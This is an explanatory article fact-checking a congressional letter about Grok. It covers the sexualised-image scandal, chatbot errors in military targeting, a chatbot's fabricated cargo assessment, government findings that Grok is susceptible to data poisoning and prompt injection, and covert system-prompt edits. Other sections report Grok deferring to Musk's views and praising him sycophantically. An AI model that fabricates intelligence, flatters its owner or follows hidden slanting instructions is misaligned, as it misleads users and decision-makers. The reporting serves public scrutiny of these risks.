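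A third study, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, mostly covers the days before Musk's posts. Bouchaud looked at 20,000 images made between 25 December and 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. In 2% of the images, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the CCDH's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and isn't limited to sexualised pictures. A Google AI model judged the ages, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

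Three teams using different methods found that between two fifths and two thirds of Grok's pictures were sexualised or nearly so. The letter's figure of "millions" is sound, though slightly above the Times's minimum. The figure of 23,000 is based on one organisation's count of 101 pictures, and the letter rightly calls it an estimate.

### Did Musk tell engineers to "embrace" it?

Raskin and Garcia write that Musk "reportedly directed Grok's engineers" to embrace making sexualised material, but the Washington Post investigation they cite does not report such an order. It says that the company, xAI, "embraced making sexualised material" as part of a push to make Grok more popular.

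Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, some anonymously, and obtained internal documents. In spring 2025, a few weeks before Musk left government, xAI asked staff who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and other disturbing content. Two former employees confirmed this. The company had earlier told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer that had changed, and an employee who worked on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nudes. The employee estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of the requests they saw to undress someone.

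Much of the article is about other products, such as Ani, an animated companion that xAI released in 2025 with instructions to be jealous, possessive and "always a little horny". Another team trained Grok's voice features on sexually explicit conversations. None of this involved altering a stranger's photograph, but the reporters also describe xAI loosening its limits on sexual material more generally.

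X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the Post's sources. X usually caught child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, which would not include a newly generated picture. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. In June 2025, a post complaining that Grok was undressing women in photographs got more than 27 million views.

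The evidence about Musk himself is less direct. After leaving government he was constantly at xAI's offices, where he repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok, in meetings. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who was in a custody dispute with him over their son, said he used to show her messages in which he told engineers to make Grok more "based". The word is internet slang for defiantly un-woke, which suggests he was more interested in Grok's attitude than in nudity. Musk clearly set the goal that the sexual material served, and he appeared to encourage users in January, but the article leaves open whether he ordered the material.

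Neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed request for comment. In January, Musk had said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok." He said Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that xAI fixed such bugs at once. The CCDH's estimate included images of children in underwear and swimwear, so Musk could be telling the truth about naked images even if the estimate is right.

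The attention helped the business. Downloads of the Grok app rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same days in December, and Musk boasted about its app store ranking. French prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

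### The Wyoming allegations

The letter also mentions "a Wyoming man" who used Grok to make and spread thousands of explicit images of his "11-year-old stepdaughter". It presents this as fact and omits the claim's legal status. The claim comes from a civil lawsuit against xAI, in which the stepdaughter is an anonymous plaintiff. Engadget's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) reports her allegation that he made more than 7,000 images with Grok and traded them online. He died two days after police searched his devices, so the claim against him will not go to a criminal trial.

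The congressmen also seem to have misunderstood the plaintiff's age, although the allegation is no less serious if she is now an adult. She was eleven in one of the photographs. Engadget calls her a woman, but SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) calls her a minor. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) fits Engadget's version better, since it describes images of the new plaintiffs "as children".

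### Lawsuits and investigations

She joined a case that three teenagers in Tennessee had started. The plaintiffs want to make it a class action that would also cover other victims, who they estimate include at least thousands of minors. In July 2026 they added a second company, Stability AI, whose image model they say was released without adequate safeguards. A separate proposed class action accuses xAI of training Grok on its own abusive output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

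xAI blames the people who typed the requests. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, its first lawsuit against a user. As Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out, the company was at that time defending itself against suits that argued the opposite. Both could be at fault, since a user can commit a crime with a tool that its maker released without reasonable precautions.

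State governments have mostly targeted Grok's maker, xAI. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and nine days later the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL DEMANDS ACTION FROM XAI* (2026) announced a letter to the company from 35 attorneys general of both parties. The attorneys general acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems but wrote that Grok "merits special attention", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said many of the posts appeared to be in "clear violation" of the federal ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography that he had helped pass, though he also said X was taking the matter seriously, according to eWeek's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk Over Grok's Sexualized AI Deepfakes*. Criticism of the images was therefore less partisan than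 the congressional letter.

Virginia and Oregon, which both have Democratic attorneys general, sued under consumer protection law on 23 November 2026, less than four weeks after the date on the letter. Virginia's complaint says the companies removed standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" to win users for a lagging product. SpaceX had by then bought xAI, and the business now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes a statement in which the business called such material abhorrent and said it had acted promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. X did impose its first limit eight days after Musk's bikini post, but if the Post's sources are right, the warnings had started long before.

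Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January. By October it was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom dropped the part about keeping children away from pornography after X changed its age checks, but kept the parts about illegal content and how X handles complaints.

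The European Commission is examining X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under the law mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is part of X's service, or at least closely related to it, and that X had no right to leave it out. The Commission had not ruled when she wrote on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

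Despite the images, the Defense Department reportedly agreed in February to let xAI into classified systems, according to a letter of complaint from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

### "A predilection for child pornography"

An image generator makes what users ask for unless the company has stopped it, so "predilection" is the wrong word. About one in every 200 pictures in the CCDH's sample was a sexualised image of a child. That rate is appalling for a mainstream product, and it reflects what some users requested and what xAI failed to block. It would have been accurate and damning enough for the congressmen to say that xAI released a tool that made such images on request and left it running for days after the public outcry began.

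The term "child pornography" is partly justified. US federal law uses it for images of minors in sexually explicit conduct, and a picture of a child in swimwear can meet the CCDH's definition without meeting the legal one. Nobody has published a count of how many of the estimated 23,000 images would meet the legal definition. Vergnolle describes all of them as child sexual abuse material, which goes beyond what the CCDH measured. But there is other evidence that Grok has produced worse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found that people had used the Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

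The phrase also conflates the software that generates images with the language model that answers questions, and a missing safeguard on one is weak evidence about the other. Trump could not have considered the scandal when he reportedly questioned Grok in December, because the flood of images began on the last day of that month. The scandal is a fairer objection to any use he has made of Grok since.

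Musk's "user active seconds" measure, which the Post article describes but Raskin and Garcia don't mention, is a more relevant worry for a president seeking advice from Grok than the pictures are. A company that judges its chatbot by how long people keep talking to it has a reason to encourage sycophantic answers. The reporters found explicit instructions to hold users' attention in the companions, not in the ordinary chatbot, and they did not test whether the measure had changed the chatbot's answers on politics.

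## What is known about Grok and other chatbots in the US military?

Raskin and Garcia cite reports of two military incidents from 2026, one involving a Chinese ship and the other an Iranian primary school, to show that chatbots make dangerous mistakes. The Korea Times noted that the reports don't establish that Grok was involved in either incident. The congressmen left out most of the better evidence that the military has used Grok and that officials had doubts about it.

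### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported the ship incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it. They called off the operation after officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), an AFP summary of CNN's story. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war."

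Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific wrote the report after asking a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The fullest retelling is in a weaker source, Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), published in a Substack newsletter that campaigns against AI targeting. It says that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format that conclusion as a standard intelligence report.

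If that is right, the second step did as much damage as the first, because the chatbot's guess reached commanders looking like any other intelligence report. Chatbots are very good at copying a format. Someone reading a guess in a chat window might doubt it, but an officer who receives a finished report assumes that a trained person has checked its claims.

According to Brittiney V, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them, along with a third source, said planes had already taken off. Officials called off the boarding just before it was due to start, after a closer look at the report exposed the mistake. All the sources are anonymous, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment. CNN didn't say what the ship was really carrying, so it is hard to judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was. Some industrial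 pumps and valves have nuclear uses, and a careful human analyst might have flagged those too.

CNN did not name the chatbot either. If it really had secret intercepts, it was probably running on a network cleared for classified material, unless the analyst broke the rules and typed secrets into an ordinary one. Grok was one of only a few candidates by the spring, so it shouldn't be ruled out, but that isn't evidence that the analyst used it.

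The case also differs from what TIME described in the Oval Office because Trump knew he was talking to a chatbot, while the officers who read the report on the ship apparently didn't know that one had supplied its central claim. The incident does more to support Raskin and Garcia's demand for records. Officials caught the error because they could still trace the report back to a chatbot, which they couldn't have done if the conversation no longer existed.

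### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to the Associated Press (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*).

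Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that within two weeks the Pentagon had found that an American "targeting error" was responsible. The error seems to have started with an old record. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence file on it. Military Times, citing CNN, reported that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. According to a headline in The Decoder, the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school, which would mean the government already had the correct information on file.

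Bloomberg's September investigation, which Raskin and Garcia quote, relied on officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Erfan's summary lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. His headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond that list. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology", 2026), in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, identifies the AI system as Maven.

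The Maven Smart System is targeting software made by the American company Palantir. It shows satellite pictures, drone video and intelligence databases on one screen and helps staff pick out possible targets. A language model can be attached to it, but Maven itself is not a chatbot. If a database lists a building as military, the software will treat it as military until someone corrects the entry or a newer image shows a change.

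The software speeds up targeting. It generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Planners can prepare targets weeks ahead, so we can't infer from the average how long anyone spent on the school. But if each analyst has more targets to check, each check is likely to be shorter.

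In March, former military officials and others who knew about the bombing campaign were already telling Semafor that people, not AI, were at fault for the school strike, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he traced the problem to two decades of counterterrorism, during which targeting declined as a career. By 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

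Both accounts could be true, with people failing to update the file and the software letting a short-staffed command work through its list faster than it could check the entries. Military Times reported that those asking whether any human verified the target before the launch were still waiting for an official explanation, and Frankel found in July that the full story was still unknown. Until the Pentagon releases its review, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to AI and how much to the staffing cuts.

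In the letter that House Judiciary Committee Democrats posted, Raskin and Garcia report Bloomberg's finding fairly, but they call the ship case "not an isolated or aberrational mistake" and present the Minab strike as another like it. The chatbot in the ship case apparently made something up, while at Minab, on the available evidence, the software passed on a mistake that people had made years earlier. The strike is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are error-prone, but better evidence that people stop checking when a machine gives them quick and plausible answers, which a president could do as easily as a targeting officer.

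### Claude was there first

Claude, made by Anthropic, is the chatbot with the best-documented role in these operations. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the only AI model authorised in classified settings until early 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who said the military had used Claude in the opening attack on Iran and was still using it. The Pentagon had not said exactly how, so outsiders cannot connect Claude to the choice of the school as a target.

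Albergotti also mentions reports that the military used Claude in the capture of Maduro. If those reports are right, the AI used in the operation that most worries Raskin and Garcia came from a company other than Musk's. They list Claude among the chatbots whose records Trump must keep, but their argument about Venezuela concerns only Grok. Still, Trump could have asked one chatbot how Venezuelans would react to the raid while his officers used another to plan it.

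The Fortune report supports the letter on another point. If Claude was the only model cleared for classified work, then Grok was not cleared in December 2025, when Trump reportedly asked it about capturing Maduro. Any secrets in his questions would have gone into a system that the government had not approved to handle them. Trump may not have broken any rule, because a president has wide authority over classified information, but that authority would not make a company's computers any safer. This is a stronger basis for the phrase "unsecured use" than the congressmen's Signal and Polymarket cases.

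Claude lost its special position in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it would use AI only in lawful ways and would accept no further limits from a supplier. When talks failed in late February, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which, according to Fortune, means contractors can't use its products for military work.

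### How Grok got onto military networks

The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, within a week of Grok's Hitler posts. xAI had just launched Grok for Government, the version it sells to federal agencies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling. A former defence employee told NBC News that xAI had been a late addition to the group. Senator Warren's office quotes the NBC report as saying that the company lacked the "reputation or track record" that usually leads to such contracts.

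A civilian deal followed in September 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, agreed to make Grok available to them for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. Rivals had made similar offers for a dollar or less. Such prices bring a company almost no revenue but give it a foothold in government.

In December 2025, the month of the Oval Office session, the Pentagon said it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, its in-house website for chatbots. It promised staff live information from X, among other benefits. News of an attack can appear on X before any official channel reports it. But the Cindy Steinberg hoax, which Grok treated as real in July 2025, also appeared on X, and anyone with an account can plant a false report there.

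In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX's site in Texas, Hegseth said that Grok would go live inside the Pentagon that month and that leading AI models would soon be on all its networks, including classified ones. Regulators were opening investigations into Grok's sexualised images at the time. Hegseth said he wanted AI without ideological constraints that limit lawful military uses, and that the Pentagon's AI would not be "woke". These reasons concerned what a supplier would allow and did not address whether Grok was accurate or secure enough for the work.

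The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) says that the Pentagon signed the agreement on classified systems in February. Axios reported the deal on 23 February, days before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The Pentagon had a practical reason to want Grok whatever its faults, because it was about to lose the only model it had cleared for classified work. xAI had also reportedly accepted the condition that Anthropic refused, which was to allow any lawful use. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement a few days later.

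American missiles hit the school in Minab five days after Axios reported the Grok deal. Installing a new model on an isolated network and connecting it to a targeting system would normally take longer, so Grok probably had no part in the strike. The report on the Chinese ship came later in the spring, so Grok could have been involved in that incident.

In June 2026 The Hill reported that the Pentagon's AI chief had said the military used Grok in the war with Iran. "Used" could mean anything from summarising documents to suggesting targets, and the statement doesn't link Grok to any mistake. But unlike the report on the ship, it names Grok and comes from an official on the record, so it would have given Raskin and Garcia a better military example.

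### What government reviewers found

People inside the government had tested Grok before the February agreement and disliked what they found. The Wall Street Journal reported their concerns on 27 February. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, quoted the article at length in a 15 March letter to Hegseth.

The most serious finding came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. According to the passage that the Office of Senator Warren quotes, the agency found in a classified review that Grok had "particular security concerns" that other models did not. This finding is important because the NSA apparently looked at other models too. Every language model hallucinates, and clever users can trick any of them, so a list of Grok's failures alone can't show that it is a worse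 choice than its competitors.

Some people who had reviewed Grok in the government setting told the Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, which means putting false or slanted material into the data a model depends on. For example, an attacker might publish many pages repeating the same lie about a weapon and wait for an AI company to collect them as training text. The quoted passages don't give a cause for the weakness, but one reason may be that xAI trains Grok partly on public posts from X, where anybody can publish.

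Prompt injection, which users have used on Grok, works only while the injected instruction is in the model's input, so an isolated military network that carries no posts from X would keep most of those attacks out. Isolation would not remove a falsehood that Grok had already learned from poisoned training data.

The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, who was in charge of ensuring that the department used the technology safely, also circulated memos warning about Grok. The Journal reported that he stepped down "in part" because safety and governance had become "an afterthought" in the push to expand AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter quotes that account, but her office's press release simplifies it, saying that he resigned after his memos received "little to no attention".

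The NSA's review is classified, and what the public knows of it comes from the Journal's sources. Warren may not have known much more than the Journal's readers, since she asked Hegseth to summarise the concerns of both the NSA and the GSA. She also asked how the department had dealt with each concern. If xAI had fixed the faults before the February agreement, going ahead would have been reasonable.

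Other items in her letter are weaker evidence about a military system. She notes that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations turned up on Google in 2025. Grok's "share" button had created public web pages that search engines could find. A classified network has no connection to Google, so the incident is more relevant to a president using the ordinary app.

Warren also cites Grok's advice to users on how to commit murders and terrorist attacks. The questions near the end of her list, written two weeks after the strike on Minab, are more relevant to the military. She asks whether the Pentagon planned to put Grok into "critical operational systems", what would stop it from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions", and whether anyone had put it through the department's usual testing.

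### Old complaints and new ones

Both of the letter's signatories had objected to Grok before. In July 2025, the month of the Hitler posts, Raskin joined other Jewish Democrats in a letter about Grok, and Garcia wrote to the GSA. The agency made its 42-cent deal two months later.

Warren first complained to the Pentagon in September 2025. She questioned the $200 million contract and xAI's access to sensitive government data, and asked whether Musk was benefiting improperly from his time in government, according to her office. The Pentagon expanded Grok's role three times in the following five months. Her fellow Democrat Jon Ossoff of Georgia also sent a letter in 2026.

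A coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the White House budget office in August 2025 to keep Grok out of federal agencies. Trump had just ordered agencies to buy only AI models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and the coalition argued that Grok was neither. After the image scandal, the coalition asked again, calling for an immediate suspension that included the Defense Department.

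Warren's March letter is the best one to set beside the letter of October, because it covers much of the same ground.

| Complaint | Warren to Hegseth, March 2026 | Raskin and Garcia to Trump, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic posts | An example of missing safeguards | An example of Musk's influence |
| Sexualised images | An example of missing safeguards | An example of a designer's agenda |
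| Leaks of secrets | Through Grok on classified systems | Through chatbots used by Trump and his advisers |
| Tampering with answers | Outsiders poisoning the data | The chatbot's designers, and unnamed "third parties" |
| Military mistakes | A future risk | The ship and the school |
| How xAI won its contract | A main complaint | Not among the three reasons |
| Records of conversations with chatbots | Not raised | The main demand |

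Both letters cite the same scandals but draw different conclusions. Warren treats the Hitler posts and the images as signs that xAI is careless, and reasons that it may also be careless with secrets. Raskin and Garcia treat them as signs that Musk can make Grok serve his purposes. Warren's inference is easier to support because it works even if the posts were an accident, as xAI maintains, while the congressmen's argument depends on Musk having been involved in them.

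The October letter added Trump's own use of a chatbot, the demand that he keep the records, and the two military incidents. The congressmen kept some of Warren's concerns. They asked for a briefing that would cover contracts with AI vendors and cybersecurity safeguards, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But they did not mention the NSA's review or the warnings about data poisoning in their three reasons. The poisoning reports would have given some support to their warning about third parties.

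## Has Musk steered what Grok says?

In a letter posted by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, Raskin and Garcia say there is ample evidence that designers can manipulate chatbots to suit their own agendas. Their two examples are Grok's Hitler posts, which embarrassed Musk, and its sexualised images, which had little to do with opinions. Other cases fit their claim better, including a 2025 instruction that protected both Musk and Trump from criticism.

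### Where an owner can intervene

An owner can change a chatbot's answers through its system prompt, fine-tuning, training data or the sources it searches. The system prompt is the easiest for outsiders to inspect, because users can often get a chatbot to recite it and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025.

Fine-tuning leaves no text that outsiders can read. If a company told the people who rate its model's answers to mark down criticism of its owner, outsiders would see only that the criticism became rarer. To detect that, they would have to ask the same questions before and after an update, and they still couldn't tell whether the company had ordered the change or it was a side effect. Changes to the training data are about as hard to detect, and they take longer to have an effect because the company has to train the model again.

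The company can also influence Grok's answers through search, by deciding which sites to favour. The AI researcher Shayne Longpre warned that Grok 3's choice of sources, and the weight it gave them, could skew its answers about the news, The Independent reported. Grok often lists the sources it used, but outsiders can't see what the search left out.

### Two unauthorised changes

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users pointed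 it out, and Babuschkin said "Elon was not involved at any point."

This instruction is the clearest case of someone at xAI steering Grok, because its wording is public and the company confirmed it. Grok could still search for who spreads misinformation, but it had to ignore any source that said Musk or Trump did. Someone who read only the answer would not have known that sources had been left out. Raskin and Garcia don't include the case among their examples, even though the instruction protected the president.

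The instruction was also narrow. A week earlier, users had shared screenshots in which Grok said that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty, and xAI had to patch that too. When Fortune asked about Musk, Grok answered that he "amplifies disinformation".

On 14 May 2025, Grok started answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk, who was born there, had himself promoted. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company called the change unauthorised, and The Decoder (2025) noted that it had in effect said the same about a change in February. xAI promised to let the public review every later change to the prompt, according to Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide”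 Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

xAI may be telling the truth both times. If so, one employee could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot on a huge social network without anyone checking, and could still do it three months after the first scandal. But the February change shielded Musk from criticism and the May change spread a claim he had made. Staff may have been trying to please him without orders, or someone senior may have been involved, and nothing xAI has published settles which.

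Musk's own part is clearer in a case from the summer of 2025. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's favourite subjects. A changed answer alone would usually prove little, because chatbots often answer the same question differently, but Musk had announced this change beforehand and the new answer matched his opinion.

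### Searching for Musk's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

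The data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 64 citations in one such answer, 54 of them about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*. When a user asked about New York's mayoral election, Grok wrote that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". But in AFP's own tests, Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions and did not cite him in most cases.

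Willison found no instruction in the system prompt for Grok to do this. He guessed that the model had linked two facts, that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for the company's. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

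If that explanation is right, Grok deferred to its owner without being told to, so its owner was not steering it. That offers users little reassurance, because a company can't simply delete a habit the model learned in training, as it could a bad instruction, and has to find another way to suppress it.

Grok's habit of looking up Musk's views also depended on how a question was worded. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides instead of the one-word answer he had requested. According to TIME, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react, five months after xAI's fix. Because of that timing and because the question was about other people's opinions, Grok probably didn't look up Musk's views then, although Musk was in the room and could have stated them.

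### Praise for Musk in November 2025

A month before the Oval Office meeting, Grok began praising Musk in absurd terms. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that it called him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. When the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked it to name the greatest person in history, it named Musk, citing his rockets and electric cars. MobileSyrup (2025) found other replies that rated him a better fighter than Mike Tyson and a better film star than Tom Cruise. Many of the posts later disappeared from X.

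Musk said users had tricked Grok through "adversarial prompting." This might explain some of the stranger comparisons, since people were competing to get the silliest answer. It doesn't explain Grok's answer to Suzdaltsev, whose question contains no trick, and The Daily Beast noted that many of the other prompts were open-ended too.

When Musk explained the episode, he did not say what had changed inside the company, so the cause could have been an instruction, a round of fine-tuning or another search for material about him. He mocked himself over the episode and had little to gain from it. Still, a chatbot that overrates its owner is a poor source of advice on anything that affects his companies, whether or not he wanted the flattery.

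### Tests with fixed questions

Screenshots are poor evidence of a general lean because people share the oddest answers. Several teams have therefore asked Grok and its rivals fixed sets of questions.

The New York Times test in which Grok reversed its answer on political violence used 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). Reporters asked Grok the questions through its API, the connection that software developers use, which let them swap in xAI's old system prompts. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

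On gender, though, Grok moved sharply towards Musk's position. It said there were "potentially infinite" genders with the 8 July prompt and two with the 11 July prompt. The Times also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The instructions therefore caused much of the slant, even if they pushed a third of the answers in a direction Musk presumably didn't want.

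The Washington Post's June 2026 test, reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), also removed those instructions. The Post used more than two dozen questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter record whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The word limit probably made one-sided answers more common, because it left little room for a second argument.

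Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, although Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles. The Decoder suggested that Grok had learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their answers. An owner who wants a conservative chatbot evidently has to work against what the model learned from its training text.

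*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a Swedish study, found Grok more distinctive. It compared the positions of six models on 107 propositions from Sweden's 2026 election and calculated how closely each model's positions matched those of the other five, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Claude and Gemini each averaged 0.82 and Grok 0.63, the lowest of the six. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83. xAI is unlikely to have written an instruction about Swedish gender law, so this lean probably comes from the model itself or from very general instructions.

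Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. We would expect this pattern if Grok's owner kept adjusting it.

Other tests favour xAI. Vetto, an AI company, tested whether several models stayed neutral in conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user, across 54 scenarios. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Grok-2 mostly cited official sites and mainstream news organisations when a Reuters Institute researcher asked it in early 2025 about Germany's elections. The conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended Democrats when given sample ballots.

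Grok has also often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported that in 2025 the climate scientist Andrew Dessler found Grok repeating "well trodden denier talking points" that earlier versions had not used. That shift doesn't obviously serve Musk, who sells electric cars. Grok therefore doesn't simply repeat its owner's opinions, but Musk could still be steering it only on the subjects he cares about most.

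### Picking candidates in the 2026 midterms

On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?") (林, 2026) gives the full counts.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 1,437 | 1,437 |
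| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Share of those naming the Republican | 91.7% | 2.6% |
| Races refused all three times, with search off and the candidates listed | 441 of 479 | 43 of 479 |

The headline figure of 92% leaves out refusals and minor candidates. Grok named the Republican in 952 of all 1,437 answers, or about 66%. That is still a strong lean, and it extended to heavily Democratic districts, where Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

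The last row of the table shows that without search, GPT still chose Democrats, while Grok mostly declined to choose. In an earlier sample of 30 races without search, Grok refused 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from the model and Grok's from its searches. With search on, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers supplied the candidates' names when they turned off search.

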